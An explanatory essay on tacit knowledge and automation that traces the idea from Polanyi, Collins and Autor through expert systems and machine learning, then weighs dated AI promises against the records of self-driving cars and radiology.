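# AI promises, AI performance, and the claim that tacit knowledge resists automation for decades

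## Tacit knowledge and why it once blocked automation

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. A cyclist knows how to stay upright and an experienced doctor knows what a certain illness looks like, yet neither could write instructions good enough for a stranger to do the same. Explicit, or codified, knowledge is what people have written down or readily could. The distinction comes from philosophy, and economists later used it to explain why computers took over some jobs but not others. It is now common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), usually from people who claim both that AI will fall short of what its makers promise over the next few years and that tacit human skill will hold automation back for decades.

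AI companies can miss their promises without tacit knowledge resisting automation for decades, and the reverse is also possible. If a company promises driverless taxis in two years and delivers them in nine, it has missed its promise, but the delay was shorter than decades. If a firm promises a program that drafts routine letters and ships it on time, while people still do all home nursing until 2070, the firm has kept its promise even though the tacit skill in nursing has resisted automation for decades.

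The evidence differs too. Anyone can score a dated promise once the date has passed. Nobody can yet score a forecast of "decades" made in 2014 or 2024, so the best available test is indirect: take work that someone called too dependent on human know-how to automate, and look at what has happened to it since. Seven kinds of work allow both tests, because people also made promises about them:

- Radiology: in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.
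- Driving: in April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.
- Support and tutoring: in 2023 the educator Sal Khan foresaw an AI tutor for every student, and in February 2024 the payments company Klarna said its assistant already did the work of 700 support agents.
- Mathematics: in 2024 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy named 2026 as the target date for a superhuman AI mathematician.
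- Robots: in July 2024 Musk promised useful humanoid robots inside Tesla's own operations in 2025.
- Software: in March 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months.
- Office work: in May 2025 Amodei warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The slogan for tacit knowledge, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension*, a 1966 book by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962) had already made the argument in *Tacit Knowing*, using the example of riding a bicycle. People ride for years without knowing how they keep their balance, or with a wrong idea of how they do it, and this makes no difference to their riding.

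*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical essay, quotes Polanyi's rule for balancing on a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α at speed v must steer towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. Textbook mechanics gives the full formula as r = v²/(g tan α), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second, an easy cycling pace, a tilt of 5 degrees calls for a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, and a tilt of 10 degrees for one of about 15 metres. The calculation is simple on paper, but it is useless to a learner on the road, who would have to measure tilt and speed, work out the radius and turn the handlebars to match, over and over, while wobbling.

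Polanyi explained this by how attention works. The rider attends to the ride and only relies on the dozens of small muscular acts involved. If the rider gives those acts full attention, the performance fails, much as a word repeated twenty times loses its meaning. Teaching does not solve the problem, because the pupil must work out through their own effort how to turn the instruction into the act, and so discovers something that the teacher could not say.

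Recognition has the same structure as skill. A witness might pick out the right person at a glance, but when British police of the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, the result served only as one clue among others. Medical students learned lists of symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi thought the lists were useless until the students had practised at the bedside.

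The sociologist Harry Collins drew a second lesson from the bicycle formula. He remarked that no human can ride by following it, but a robot with much faster reactions might. If people can't use a rule, that reflects their own limits, which a machine may not share.

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, based on the obstacle to writing it down, in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*.

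Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could tell but does not. The holder may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins observed it in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. No scientist succeeded from published sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had talked with people who already had a working laser. Some of what passed between them was unknown to both sides. Early builders did not necessarily know that the electrical properties of one lead mattered, but they got it right by copying working machines with short leads. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can hardly count as knowledge if nobody had it. The objection seems fair as philosophy, but the case is still instructive for automation because the builders reproduced a necessary feature without anyone explaining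 it.

Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. Cycling is the standard example. Typing is another, since skilled typists slow down when they think about the keys. Collins held that scientists could in principle make all of this knowledge explicit, and that a machine could then use it.

Collective tacit knowledge exists only in the changing practice of a community. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed Collins's book in the Polanyi Society's journal in 2011, gave the example of a flow chart for diagnosing a rash. The chart assumes that the patient found the rash troublesome enough to see a doctor, and that threshold varies from culture to culture. Collins's own example was a master baker. Engineers can mechanise much of the baking, but a community decides how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still count as good.

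Only the collective kind supports the claim that tacit knowledge will resist automation for decades. But in his reply to reviewers in the Polanyi Society's journal, Collins wrote only that people cannot make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", and added that his book contained no prophecy. He also pointed out that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to anyone trying to learn them. So when a practitioner says that a job "takes years to learn", the cause could be a deep obstacle or just a colleague who never thought to mention something.

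The term "tacit knowledge" is often also used for a different idea, local knowledge. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of the shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty steamers, or the estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. Such knowledge may be easy to put into words, but it is held by one person in one place, goes out of date quickly, and appears in no book. In an office it includes which client dislikes phone calls and why the billing software must never run on a Friday. Even a skilled outsider lacks it, whether that outsider is a new employee or a machine.

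### From a slogan to an economic argument

Economists took up Polanyi to explain why industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, answered this by looking at tasks instead of occupations or schooling. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. This definition covers bookkeeping and placing a windscreen on an assembly line, regardless of whether the work is dull. They called a task nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to program them, and quoted Polanyi on this point. Their examples were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque.

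The model behind the paper is short. Output Q depends on routine labour L_R, computer capital C and nonroutine labour L_N:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The model adds routine labour and computing together, so one replaces the other unit for unit, and a routine worker can earn no more than the price of the computing that does the same amount of work. It multiplies this total by nonroutine labour. When computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, which raises the total and makes each hour of nonroutine work more valuable. If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the nonroutine wage.

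American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the pattern. Routine work declined from the 1970s on, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. Autor and colleagues calculated that the model could account for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998.

This account depends on the assumption that computers follow "explicit programmed rules". A footnote excludes pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, because it had so far played little part in the computer revolution. That was reasonable as economic history, but it meant the argument could fail if such software came to play a larger part.

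A decade later Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, gave the obstacle its name. Boiled down, Polanyi's paradox goes like this:

1. A computer does a task by following a procedure.
2. Somebody has to state that procedure before the computer can follow it.
3. For many tasks, from cracking an egg on the rim of a bowl to writing a persuasive paragraph, nobody can state the procedure.
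4. So computers cannot do those tasks, however cheap computing becomes.
5. Most work mixes several kinds of task, so cheaper computing makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable.

Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the price of computing had by then fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people calculated by hand. If price had been what blocked automation, that fall would have removed the obstacle long before.

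Engineers had one way around the problem that was consistent with all five steps. They could change the surroundings until the task became routine. Robots install windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position. In 2014 repair firms still sent a technician, because replacing a broken windscreen required too much improvisation for a robot. In warehouses using the Kiva system, which Amazon had bought in 2012, robots carried whole shelves across a flat floor to human workers, who did all the handling of goods. Autor called this environmental control. It shrinks the tacit part of a job and moves it to one spot, but it requires rebuilding the workplace.

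Autor's forecast was milder than people have since made it out to be. He expected a sizeable group of middle-skill jobs to persist "in coming decades", partly because their tasks resist programming and partly because he thought firms could not easily separate the tasks that one worker does together. His 2014 paper describes a dispute among computer scientists over whether machine learning would get round the paradox, and leaves it open. Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, credits him with the stronger view that machines would never fully substitute for tacit knowledge.

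### Expert systems and the bottleneck

Computer scientists ran into the paradox long before it had a name. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules, which a separate routine chains together to reach a conclusion. Getting the rules out of the specialist became a trade called knowledge engineering. The engineer talked through cases with the expert, turned the answers into rules, and ran the program on new cases. The engineer then showed the expert the program's mistakes, corrected the rules, and repeated the process.

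MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. One of its rules was roughly that if an organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain stain), is round and grows in chains, then it is probably a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4, the program raised the certainty to 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82.

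MYCIN did surprisingly well in a blind comparison that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979. Eight specialists judged treatment plans for ten meningitis patients and found 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the five members of Stanford's medical faculty who took part. Ten cases is a small test, and MYCIN never entered routine hospital use, partly because a doctor had to type in the facts at a terminal. Those facts included what the doctor had seen and judged at the bedside, so the doctor did much of the tacit work before the program started.

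John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it in 1980 to check customers' orders and work out which cables, cabinets and boards each computer needed. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. The task suited the method because Digital's own engineers had designed the parts and much of the knowledge was already explicit. Even so, Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to more than 6,000 rules, about half of which changed every year as the products changed.

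Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, held that a program's power comes much more from the knowledge it contains than from its reasoning methods. If so, the slowest step in building an expert system is getting the knowledge into it, and from the late 1970s Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. Experts would offer a rule, see the program make mistakes with it, and then explain that the rule does not really hold once you have seen enough cases.

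Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley and a critic of AI since the 1960s, thought the bottleneck was permanent. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* sets out his six levels of skill: beginner, advanced beginner, competent, proficient, expert, and master. Beginners follow rules, but people at higher levels mostly stop following them consciously. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts asked for rules fall back on the ones beginners learn, because those are the ones they can put into words. A program built from those rules, they argued, might become competent but would not reach expertise.

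Dreyfus's prediction held up well for rule-based programs. Interest in expert systems collapsed around the end of the 1980s, partly because of the cost of keeping thousands of rules up to date. MYCIN's score against the Stanford faculty suggests, contrary to Dreyfus, that written rules can get further than "competent" in a narrow field, but few fields turned out to be that narrow.

### Learning from examples

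Machine learning challenges step 2 of the argument, that somebody has to state the procedure. The programmer writes a general formula with many adjustable values, called parameters, and a way of improving them. Neural networks are one family of such formulas. A training run takes an example, such as a photograph labeled "chair", computes the formula's output, and measures the error. It then changes every parameter w slightly in the direction that reduces the error L, according to the update w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the change. It repeats these steps with further examples, millions of times. Engineers check the result on examples kept out of training.

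Autor himself uses the example of a chair. A definition that requires legs, arms, a seat and a back excludes many chairs, while a looser one includes tables. A child can recognize a chair without being able to say why it is one. Training a network requires no definition, only pictures that somebody has sorted correctly. That person doesn't have to explain the sorting, much as the laser builders passed on the short lead without knowing that it mattered. Steps 1 and 3 remain true, because the trained network follows a procedure that people still cannot state. They cannot simply read it off the network's parameters either, but automation no longer requires anyone to state it.

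In 2003, economists listed reading handwriting on a cheque, a standard example of nonroutine work, among the tasks for which nobody had programmable rules. Five years earlier, Yann LeCun and colleagues had described a neural-network system, already in commercial use, that read several million bank cheques a day. It read only the amounts and could pass doubtful cheques to a person. The economists were right that nobody had such rules, but automating the task no longer depended much on having them.

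In his 2011 review, Henry wrote that a machine probably could not reliably identify a rash that changed shape and moved about the body. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues trained a network on about 130,000 images of skin disease, and it matched 21 dermatologists at telling cancers from harmless growths in photographs. Classifying a photograph of a single growth is easier than identifying a rash that changes and moves. But Henry based his doubt on the claim that recognising a rash draws on collective tacit knowledge, and the network had evidently learned much of what the dermatologists knew about appearance from the labels.

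In 2014, Autor doubted that a program comparing only appearances could recognise an object's purpose or handle exceptions. A chair is made for sitting on, and a traffic cone looks a little like one, though people can't comfortably sit on it. Such a program might be right on average but wrong in the unusual cases that matter most. Dreyfus and his brother had raised a related worry in 1988, that any set of examples allows many generalisations, and a network might need something like a human body and human needs to settle on the ones people find natural. Unlike the argument from explicit rules, these objections apply to learning machines, and people still raise them in disputes about reliability.

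Autor has since revised his position. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides from March, uses Polanyi's distinction to separate AI from what the slides call "trad computing". Older computers handled the explicit part of work. Tacit knowledge, which people often learn by immersion and practice, now appears on the slide about what makes AI different. On that reading, the paradox describes a period in the history of computing that has ended.

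### What learning needs instead

Dropping step 2 does not make automation free. Learning from examples has requirements of its own, and they pick out different work as difficult.

Machine learning needs records of people doing the task. Banks already had piles of cheques, and hospitals had archives of images. The local knowledge Hayek described is often missing from any record, since nobody writes down why the billing software must not run on a Friday. Much bodily skill is also unrecorded. A video of a plumber shows the movements but not the force the fingers apply.

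Training also needs a signal that can distinguish good results from bad ones easily and many times over. A label on a photograph provides one, as does a game that ends in a win or a loss. Teaching is harder because a lesson's effect may show only months later, mixed with the effects of everything else in the pupil's life. For Collins's baker, the signal is the judgment of a community, so someone has to collect that judgment for each loaf.

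The work also has to change slowly enough for old examples to still apply. Piore, an economist who spent decades watching factories install new equipment, gives reasons to think that it often changes. Engineers set up a machine and gradually hand it over to operators with less schooling, who come to understand it differently, have great trouble explaining how, and often alter it to suit themselves. At the Swedish ironworks of Horndal, productivity rose by 2% a year for fifteen years with no new investment, apparently through such small discoveries. Piore compares tacit knowledge to a language, which outgrows its grammar book through use. A system trained on last year's practice could therefore be good at a job that has since changed. This is a real difficulty, but a milder one than Polanyi's, because new examples can fix it. How long it delays automation depends on how fast the work changes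 and how fast the system can learn the changes.

### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems behind the recent promises are language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict text. During training, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word of a passage, or strictly the next token, which may be part of a word. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69. Training makes small adjustments to the model to reduce this error, which shifts probability towards the words that people wrote.

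Text can record tacit skill as well as explicit knowledge. A persuasive paragraph shows how a skilled writer persuades, even though it doesn't state the rules, and the internet holds billions of such examples. In 2014, Autor included writing a persuasive paragraph among his examples of tacit tasks. His 2026 slides report a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which 453 professionals did writing tasks from their own occupations, some of them with the language model ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, average time fell from 27 minutes to 17, and average grades rose from 3.8 to 4.5 out of 7. Most of the people with access submitted the model's text with little or no editing, and their editing did not improve grades. The tasks were short and self-contained, so they left out most of the local knowledge that office writing depends on. Even so, the result for composition itself is hard to reconcile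 with step 4.

A model trained only to predict text can continue documents but does not yet do what a user wants, so developers also train it on feedback. In one method, people compare two answers and mark the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. In another, the feedback comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a calculation's final number is right. Where no such check exists, developers may have experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers. This brings back some of Feigenbaum's bottleneck, because the experts must again put into words what they look for.

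An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It might search for a file, change it, run a program, read the error message and try again. Agents matter to the argument because few jobs consist of answering a single question, and because an agent can look up some local knowledge if someone has stored it where the agent can reach it.

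Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can contain only tasks that someone managed to specify and score, so it favours work that also suits training. High scores are therefore good evidence about that kind of work, but weaker evidence about the rest of a job.

Finally, a language model's parameters usually stop changing when training ends, so its underlying skill stays the same until the developer trains it again. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday may remember it on Tuesday. The model can reread notes from Monday if someone saved them and provides them. Researchers call improvement from experience on the job continual learning, and it would be directly relevant to Piore's moving target and Hayek's particular circumstances.

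## Self-driving cars

In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane named driving through city traffic as a task whose rules nobody could write down. A year later, in *The new division of labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) described a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, in a passage that *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* reproduces. The driver faces "a wall of images and sounds" from oncoming cars, traffic lights, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman, and must estimate where each one is and how likely it is to be a hazard. Levy and Murnane thought it "at present enormously difficult" to put this knowledge into software, except in highly structured situations.

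The claim that driving resists automation was correct in 2004. In March of that year DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered a million dollars to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross about 142 miles of the Mojave desert, and the best one got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, with human drivers in the traffic. The qualifying tests included a left turn across moving cars, and six vehicles completed the contest.

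Google then hired several of the engineers. By 2011, according to American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It*, seven Google cars had covered 140,000 miles of public road with a person aboard who seldom intervened. It was easy to conclude that a product was close, and executives said so:

- In December 2015 Elon Musk expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". Two years later Tesla's customers still had to watch the road.
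- In September 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving fleets would account for "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years". Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021.
- In April 2019 Musk said that the million robotaxis would come "next year for sure". Tesla had none at the end of 2020. It began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

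Google's self-driving project, renamed Waymo in 2016, opened a driverless service to the general public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, thirteen years after the contest on the air base. Waymo also missed its own 2018 target of adding up to 20,000 cars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the fleet in February 2026 at 3,000 cars, giving a little over 400,000 rides a week, or about 60,000 a day.

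### The service in late 2026

Waymo was running in 15 American cities by the end of October (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). The most recent ride count covers California, where the state regulator collects the data. Hubbard calculated that there were about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September, up 50% from a year earlier (*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). In China, the largest operator, Baidu, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

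Waymo is a real business, but at February's rate it still accounted for fewer than one in ten thousand of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. At intersections, where left turns across traffic happen, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had an estimated 169, presumably because many of Waymo's were other drivers hitting its cars from behind.

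These are the company's own figures, though they draw on crash reports it must file with the federal regulator. The human estimate is adjusted upward because people do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, Waymo's advantage would shrink to roughly three quarters, which is still large. Quartz (2026) reported a more serious objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the five areas it covers get little snow. So the figures are good evidence about driving on mapped city streets in warm places, but weaker evidence about driving in general.

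### What drivers know, and how the cars learned it

Traffic law is explicit knowledge, but turning left also takes tacit knowledge. Drivers judge whether an oncoming car will slow down by its speed, its place in the lane and perhaps a slight dip of the bonnet, and few could list the cues they use. They also rely on local customs. In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes the instant the light turns green, and oncoming drivers let it happen even though they have legal priority. *Cars and Automatic Programming*, a sceptic's essay, asks whether a self-driving car could learn to drive in both Mumbai and New York, given their different traffic cultures. Knowledge of such customs is, in Harry Collins's terms, collective tacit knowledge, the kind with the strongest claim to resist automation.

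Nobody had to put drivers' tacit knowledge into words, because traffic can be recorded. A test car with cameras, radar and laser scanners logs the position of every vehicle and pedestrian near it several times a second. To make a training example, engineers cut the log at some moment, give a neural network the second before the cut, and have it predict the next eight seconds. The log already records what happened in those eight seconds, so nobody needs to label anything.

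The network assigns probabilities to several possible futures. It might give 0.7 to the oncoming car continuing and 0.3 to it slowing to let the other driver turn. Training uses the same error measure as for language models, −ln p, which is 0.36 if the car continued and 1.20 if it slowed. Over millions of such moments, the network becomes good at telling a car that is about to brake from one that isn't. If the recordings come from Pittsburgh, they include examples of the local custom of letting an oncoming driver turn left first.

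Copying the human driver's actions worked less well. Mayank Bansal and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2018 that a network trained on 30 million recorded examples, about 60 days of driving, still could not handle complex traffic. The recordings showed almost nothing but good driving, so they included few examples of a car away from the middle of the lane. When the car drifted slightly, the network steered badly and the car drifted further. The researchers partly fixed this by shifting the car's position in the recordings, training the network to steer back, and penalising it for collisions in invented examples.

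Engineers can also use simulation to rerun a recorded left turn with a faster oncoming car or a cyclist hidden behind a van. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set off the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are weak evidence on their own because Waymo tested its own software in its own simulator, but the intersection figures from real streets are consistent with them.

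Detailed maps are an older kind of solution, which Autor discussed in 2014 as environmental control, repeating a quip among computer scientists that Google's car drove on maps, not roads. A detailed map simplifies driving, much as a flat warehouse floor simplifies the work of a robot carrying shelves, but it doesn't show what an oncoming driver will do next. Mapping also no longer seems to limit Waymo's service much. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, described an expansion in October that took about a week.

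### Rare situations

A good demonstration mostly shows that a car can handle common situations, but most of the risk lies in rare ones, which engineers call the long tail.

Suppose a car has trouble with three things (the frequencies are invented). Confusing roadworks come up once in 1,000 miles, a police officer waving traffic through a red light once in 100,000, and a sofa falling off a truck once in 10 million. Google's first 140,000 miles would have included about 140 confusing roadworks, one or two such police officers and almost certainly no sofa. An engineer who wants a hundred examples of each needs 100,000 miles for the roadworks, 10 million for the police officers and a billion for the sofas. So each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes roughly ten times as much driving just to find the cases, and each fix must also leave the rest of the system working.

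California's records show part of the progress. Google's safety drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in the state's first reports, which ran to late 2015. Waymo's took over about once every 11,000 miles in 2018, a ninefold improvement in three years. But human drivers have a reported crash only about once every half a million miles. Most takeovers would not have ended in a crash, but a company could hardly justify removing the driver on those numbers alone.

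Remote staff now help with some of the scenes that Waymo's software cannot interpret. The software sends a question to a person, who looks at the situation and gives advice. The software still steers and can reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time, one for every 43 cars.

Until recently, the public did not know how often remote agents help the cars. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to say. California's data now shows that Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times between July and September 2026, about 4 times for every 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. A stop for advice is milder than a takeover by a safety driver, who steps in when the car is about to do something wrong. If Waymo's February mileage produced stops at the same rate, each agent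 had fewer than two an hour, far too few for the agents to be secretly driving the cars.

The role of remote staff in self-driving cars is still a safety issue. A Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information, according to the federal investigation that Markey's office cites. Tesla goes further by letting remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 miles per hour. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, and have since relaxed the rule.

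### How many miles prove that a car is safe

A developer who has fixed the rare failures still has to show it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving that takes. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A car exactly that dangerous would get through n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse, a tester needs a distance so long that pure luck would explain a clean record only 5% of the time:

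(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) = −2.996 / (−1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about twelve and a half years. The same formula gives much shorter distances for less serious events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
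|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |

Driving 60 miles, about the length of DARPA's 2007 course, without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one per 20 miles.

All of these distances assume a perfect record. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost equal to RAND's figure of 275 million, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other cars died. RAND's human rate counts deaths regardless of fault. If deaths in Waymo's crashes are counted the same way, one death raises the distance needed to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw a conclusion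 about deaths. It has much firmer evidence on crashes that cause serious injury or death, which its cars have at a rate of 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

Measuring the death rate precisely is even harder. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Waymo would need 42 years to cover that distance at four million miles a week.

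*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions, from RAND and two companies, relied on a statistical approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which was calculated without the approximation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list exchange, the safety engineer Phil Koopman called RAND's paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. One limit is that developers keep changing the software, so a total built up over several years combines results from different versions of the driver. Waymo's comparison pools all of its software releases in this way.

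Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could do enough test-driving before launch to prove its cars safe, as measured by deaths. Waymo worked around this by starting in suburbs where driving was easy, monitoring injury figures and expanding.

### What held the service back

Tacit knowledge probably accounts for most of the delay up to the mid-2010s, and rare situations and the need to prove safety for most of the delay after that. In October 2015 Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, alone through ordinary traffic in Austin in a car with no steering wheel. The software could evidently cope with other road users on a normal day, but the public service in Phoenix did not start for another five years.

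Waymo carried the public on city streets for five years before it offered them freeway rides in November 2025, and it suspended those rides for more than two months in 2026. Freeways have no pedestrians, left turns or traffic policemen, so they should have come first if reading other people had been the main obstacle. But a mistake at 65 miles per hour is much more likely to kill someone, so freeway driving calls for more proof that the car is safe.

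The division isn't exact, because a driver who meets a falling sofa also relies on judgment that nobody has written down, and Waymo's remote agents still supply some of that judgment. But in those cases the developers lacked examples and a way to test the result, and both kept improving as the cars drove more miles.

Regulation explains less of the delay than the companies sometimes suggested. Arizona allowed driverless cars with few requirements from 2015, yet Waymo did not open there until 2020. Texas required no state permit from 2017, and Tesla started there in 2025. California was slower, and its regulator did not allow paid driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco until August 2023. It approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties in August 2026. California had some reason for caution, because in October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian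 about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

Cost now seems to matter more for how fast the service spreads. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though both figures include other businesses. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles that quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas. In either case, Waymo pays for the empty miles, including the cost of remote help, which rises with distance driven rather than the number of rides.

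## Radiology

Software has taken over only part of a radiologist's job, whereas Waymo's cars do nearly all of a driver's. The United States has more radiologists than it had ten years ago.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists because it would get far more experience. *Is the singularity near* includes his hedge, "It might be ten years", which most retellings omit. A forum thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, puts the end of the ten years at November 2026.

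Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. Employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

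These increases are smaller than they sound. Growth of 10% is only slightly faster than population growth, and the population is also ageing and needs more scans. Radiologists' pay rose by 48% between 2015 and 2025, but prices rose by about a third. Still, a student who took Hinton's advice would have stayed out of a well-paid profession that is now short of staff.

In May 2025 Hinton said that he had meant his forecast to cover only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He explained the error in a 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. Cheaper reading had led to more scans, which he had not expected. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who didn't much like people and had found a job that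 consisted only of interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but says he does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put his error at about a factor of three, which would move the five-year deadline to about 2031.

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak in 2016, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could learn, but whether hospitals would still need radiologists also depended on many other factors.

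### Learning to read a scan

Reading an X-ray is one of Polanyi's examples of a tacit skill. His book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student learning to do it. At first the student sees only a heart and ribs with some blotches between them, and the experts seem to be making things up. After a few weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see the lungs. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second each, too briefly to work through a checklist, and the radiologists still caught about 70% of the abnormalities.

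Hospitals had for years stored scans with the reports radiologists wrote after reading them. CheXNet, a neural network from 2017, was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Software labelled the X-rays by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases, so no radiologist had to explain how to recognise pneumonia. According to Works in Progress, CheXNet detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists and takes less than a second per scan.

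American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models, but most look for a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover even a modest part of a day's work. A model's accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which may use slightly different equipment. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave in the image.

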